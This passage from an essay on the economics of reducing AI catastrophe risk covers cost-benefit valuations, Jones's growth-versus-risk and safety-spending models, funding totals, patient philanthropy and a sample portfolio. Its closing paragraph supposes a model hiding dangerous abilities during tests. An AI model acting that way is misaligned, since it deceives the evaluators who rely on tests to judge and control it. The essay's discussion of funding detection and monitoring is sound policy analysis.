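Two abolished offices are weak evidence, and the example of Germany's court suggests a different conclusion. The court has more power than either office had, and parliament obeyed its ruling. Governments would find it much harder to abolish, partly because it also protects the rights of people alive today. Giving an established institution a duty to future people may therefore be safer than giving a new institution strong powers. This wouldn't help where the government can rewrite the constitution, as Hungary's did.

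The Welsh committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Jane Hutt, the minister then responsible, had told the committee that she saw no need for stronger enforcement. For AI, the right to sue would be most useful alongside a specific rule, such as a ban on releasing models without an independent test. A judge can easily tell whether a regulator let a company break that rule, but not whether the regulator gave enough thought to effects in the year 2200.

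## How much to spend, on what, and when

A finance minister who cares only about people alive today can still justify spending heavily to prevent an AI catastrophe. When US agencies write safety rules, they put a price on reducing the risk of death. They estimate this price from, for example, what people pay for smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, which is roughly the figure the agencies use.

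At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Cutting 0.1 percentage points from the chance that they all die is worth a thousandth of that, or $3.3 trillion, which is about a tenth of what the US produces in a year.

The price is based on small risks and does not hold for large ones. At that price, a cut of 0.1 percentage points comes to $10,000 a person, which many families could pay over a decade, but a cut of ten points comes to $1 million a person, which they could not.

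### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this reasoning to AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that would kill at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of precautions that would cost the US less than $400 billion over the decade, and value the benefit like this:

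1. The precautions lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. This saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

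About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the precautions pass the test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund all precautions that pass. They think voters would reject a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices for future generations, and that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

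The argument depends on its first step, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, and their best guess is five times higher. But they don't estimate how much a given sum would reduce the risk. If the precautions reduced it by less than about 0.06 percentage points, they would cost more than they were worth.

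The total is also a poor guide to whether the AI spending is worthwhile. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the whole set could pass their cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. Judged separately by their method, the AI work pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000, which seems likely enough.

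### Growth against extinction

Preventing catastrophe may also mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can use AI to grow faster but risks extinction every year it does so. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

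**δ × v ≤ g**

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is worth 10%, so society should continue. At a 2% risk, the loss is worth 12%, and society should stop at once.

Even at 1%, society should eventually stop running the AI. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, so v rises, and when it reaches 10 the gamble is no longer worthwhile. How soon this happens depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If a dollar does only a quarter as much good, society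 should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. On the more cautious assumption about the value of money, faster growth justifies at most a 4.9% chance of extinction, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, faster growth would justify a 29% chance, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

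That 29% depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people disagree. The choice is also only between using AI now and never using it. A ten-year delay that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would still bring most of the medical benefits, and would be better than either option. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds the option of a pause to Jones's first model. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

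### The best share of output to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. They should increase spending until another dollar does as much good through safety as through consumption. This gives

**s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L**

where s is the share of output spent on safety, δ is the chance of extinction, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk, an L of 180 and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its output.

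For a fuller answer, Jones specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. If society spends the equivalent of x years of output in total, the remaining risk is

**δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]**

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's output would remove. Jones starts with a 1% risk over ten years, sets φ and ξ at one half, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

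| Change to the assumptions | Best share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, as it does in the 80% row, because society needs to spend less. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

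The model's answer depends heavily on whose forecast it uses. With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the best share of output to spend is zero when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, so the US should spend nothing under this model. The AI experts' estimate of 3%, or about 0.4% a decade, would justify spending over 5% of output, which is more than $1.5 trillion a year. Both spending figures are probably too low, because the model ignores catastrophes that leave survivors, which both groups thought were more likely than extinction.

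### Adding future people

On their lowest estimate of the future population, Greaves and MacAskill found that $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. Their calculation amounts to this:

**lives saved per $100 = chance of catastrophe × share of catastrophes that $1 billion prevents × number of lives at stake ÷ 10 million**

They put the first two inputs at 0.1% and 1%. The third makes by far the biggest difference, because their highest estimate of it is ten billion times their lowest, while the expert estimates they cite for the risk vary only from 1% to 10%.

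If only the eight billion people alive today count, $100 spent on reducing the risk saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the same money spent on bed nets. Assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe increases this to 0.08, more than three times as many as bed nets. For someone who doubts longtermism, the result therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe and on how much of that risk the spending removes, and the estimate of the second is little better than a guess. In Jones's starting case, the first $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of the risk, almost 900 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

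Yet Jones recommends enormous spending because a government will pay far more to save a life than a donor needs to. If the risk is 1%, Jones's $1 billion would save about 900 of the people now alive, at $1.1 million each. That is a good use of money for a government that pays up to $10 million to save a citizen, but a very poor one for a donor who could save a life with bed nets for $4,000.

### What people spend now

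Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that the only major foundation focusing on AI safety spent less than $30 million a year on it. That foundation, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million for AI safety in 2025 and expects over $1 billion in 2026. The best public count of all such grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders:

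| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| The other ten | About $97 million | About $400 million |
| Total | About $0.57 billion | About $1.85 billion |

These totals are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and a commitment made in 2026 may pay for work until 2029. The totals also leave out government institutes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could easily exceed all the grants. Grants alone come to about 0.006% of US output, but total spending must be closer to Jones's 1% than that figure suggests.

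If each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does about a thirtieth as much good once the budget has grown thirtyfold, so estimates made before that growth would be too high. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on long-term projects being neglected, and they are unsure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best ones.

Money may no longer be the main constraint on AI safety work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that might otherwise go unspent. A commenter objected that five existing organisations could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that some of them might not meet the foundation's standard and its staff had no time to check the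 others. A small donor who knows one of these organisations well may therefore fund good work that the largest funder has missed.

### Comparing actions

Funders often compare problems by scale (how much harm the problem could do), neglect (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much difference more money would make). Multiplying the first by the third and dividing by the current budget gives a rough value for the next dollar. These figures are invented:

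| | Technical safety research | Audits for secret loyalties in military AI | Special shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk it addresses | 2 percentage points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Share of that risk removed by doubling the budget | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Current budget | $1.5 billion | $50 million | $10 million |
| Risk removed by the next $10 million | 0.0007 points | 0.005 points | 0.0005 points |

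Audits are the best use of the next $10 million because few people fund them, although safety research addresses four times as much risk. Shelters are even more neglected, but they would help in so few disasters that they still come last. Audits would lose their advantage once their budget reached about $375 million, so a funder with $1 billion should spend only part of it on them. The share of risk that each option would remove is the hardest figure to estimate, and it is also missing from Shulman and Thornley's argument.

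### Spend now, or invest and spend later?

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that many donors should wait to give. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the arithmetic. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $130,000 in one century and $17 million in two. Other funders' impatience strengthens the argument. In Trammell's model in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), patient funders often invest everything for long periods while impatient ones pay for today's needs. The charity adviser Founders Pledge has set up a fund on this principle and explains its reasons in *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*.

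Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that a donor could give money to poor people now and let them invest it themselves. This is a good objection to investing on behalf of people who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to people not yet born, because a donor can't give them money now.

For AI, the greater problem is that the money may arrive too late. Let r be the investment return and h the yearly chance that the opportunity disappears. After t years, each dollar has an expected value of

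**[(1 + r) × (1 − h)]^t**

The opportunity could disappear because of a catastrophe or a lock-in, but also because people had built advanced AI safely and no longer needed the help. So h can be much higher than the risk of disaster. If there is an even chance that the decisive period will be over within about eight years, h is roughly 8%. With a return of 5%:

| Years of waiting | Value of $1 if h is 0.5% | Value of $1 if h is 8% |
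|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.55 | $0.71 |
| 20 | $2.40 | $0.50 |
| 50 | $8.93 | $0.18 |

Waiting is better than spending now if h is below about 4.8%, and worse if h is higher. Trammell's case for waiting should therefore be persuasive to someone who expects advanced AI in 2090, but not to someone who expects it in 2032.

Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It also expects other donors to bring much more money into the field. If they do, a dollar saved until 2030 will compete with many others. Saved money would face less competition if the other funders were impatient and spent theirs early.

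A short delay to learn something is easier to defend. Greaves and MacAskill point out that research into which projects work can be worth more than any project available now, provided later funders act on the results.

### A portfolio for a doubtful funder

Suppose a foundation has $10 million. Its trustees don't trust any forecast of extinction and give little weight to people born after 2100. They could divide the money like this:

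| Use | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic detection and cleaner indoor air | $3.5 million | Ordinary pandemics justify it, even if AI never helps anyone to make a virus |
| Independent tests of AI models and research on monitoring | $2.5 million | The results would help to settle whether the danger is real, and better monitoring also prevents fraud and cyberattacks |
| Bed nets | $2 million | They would save about 500 lives at $4,000 each, even if every belief about AI is wrong |
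| Audits and legal safeguards against AI-assisted coups | $1 million | A coup would harm people alive now, and a small grant can matter in a field with few funders |
| Reserve, to spend within three years | $1 million | The trustees can respond to new evidence without betting that advanced AI is decades away |

The evidence is strongest for the first and third items. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. At that cost, the country should pay up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also hedges in this way. It has committed money to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to programmes that save and improve lives now (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support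 From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

The trustees should decide in advance what findings would change how they divide the money. If independent testers found a model that hid dangerous abilities during tests, for example, the reserve and the next year's bed-net money could go to monitoring. If three years of rigorous testing found no such model, the reserve could buy enough nets to save another 250 lives.
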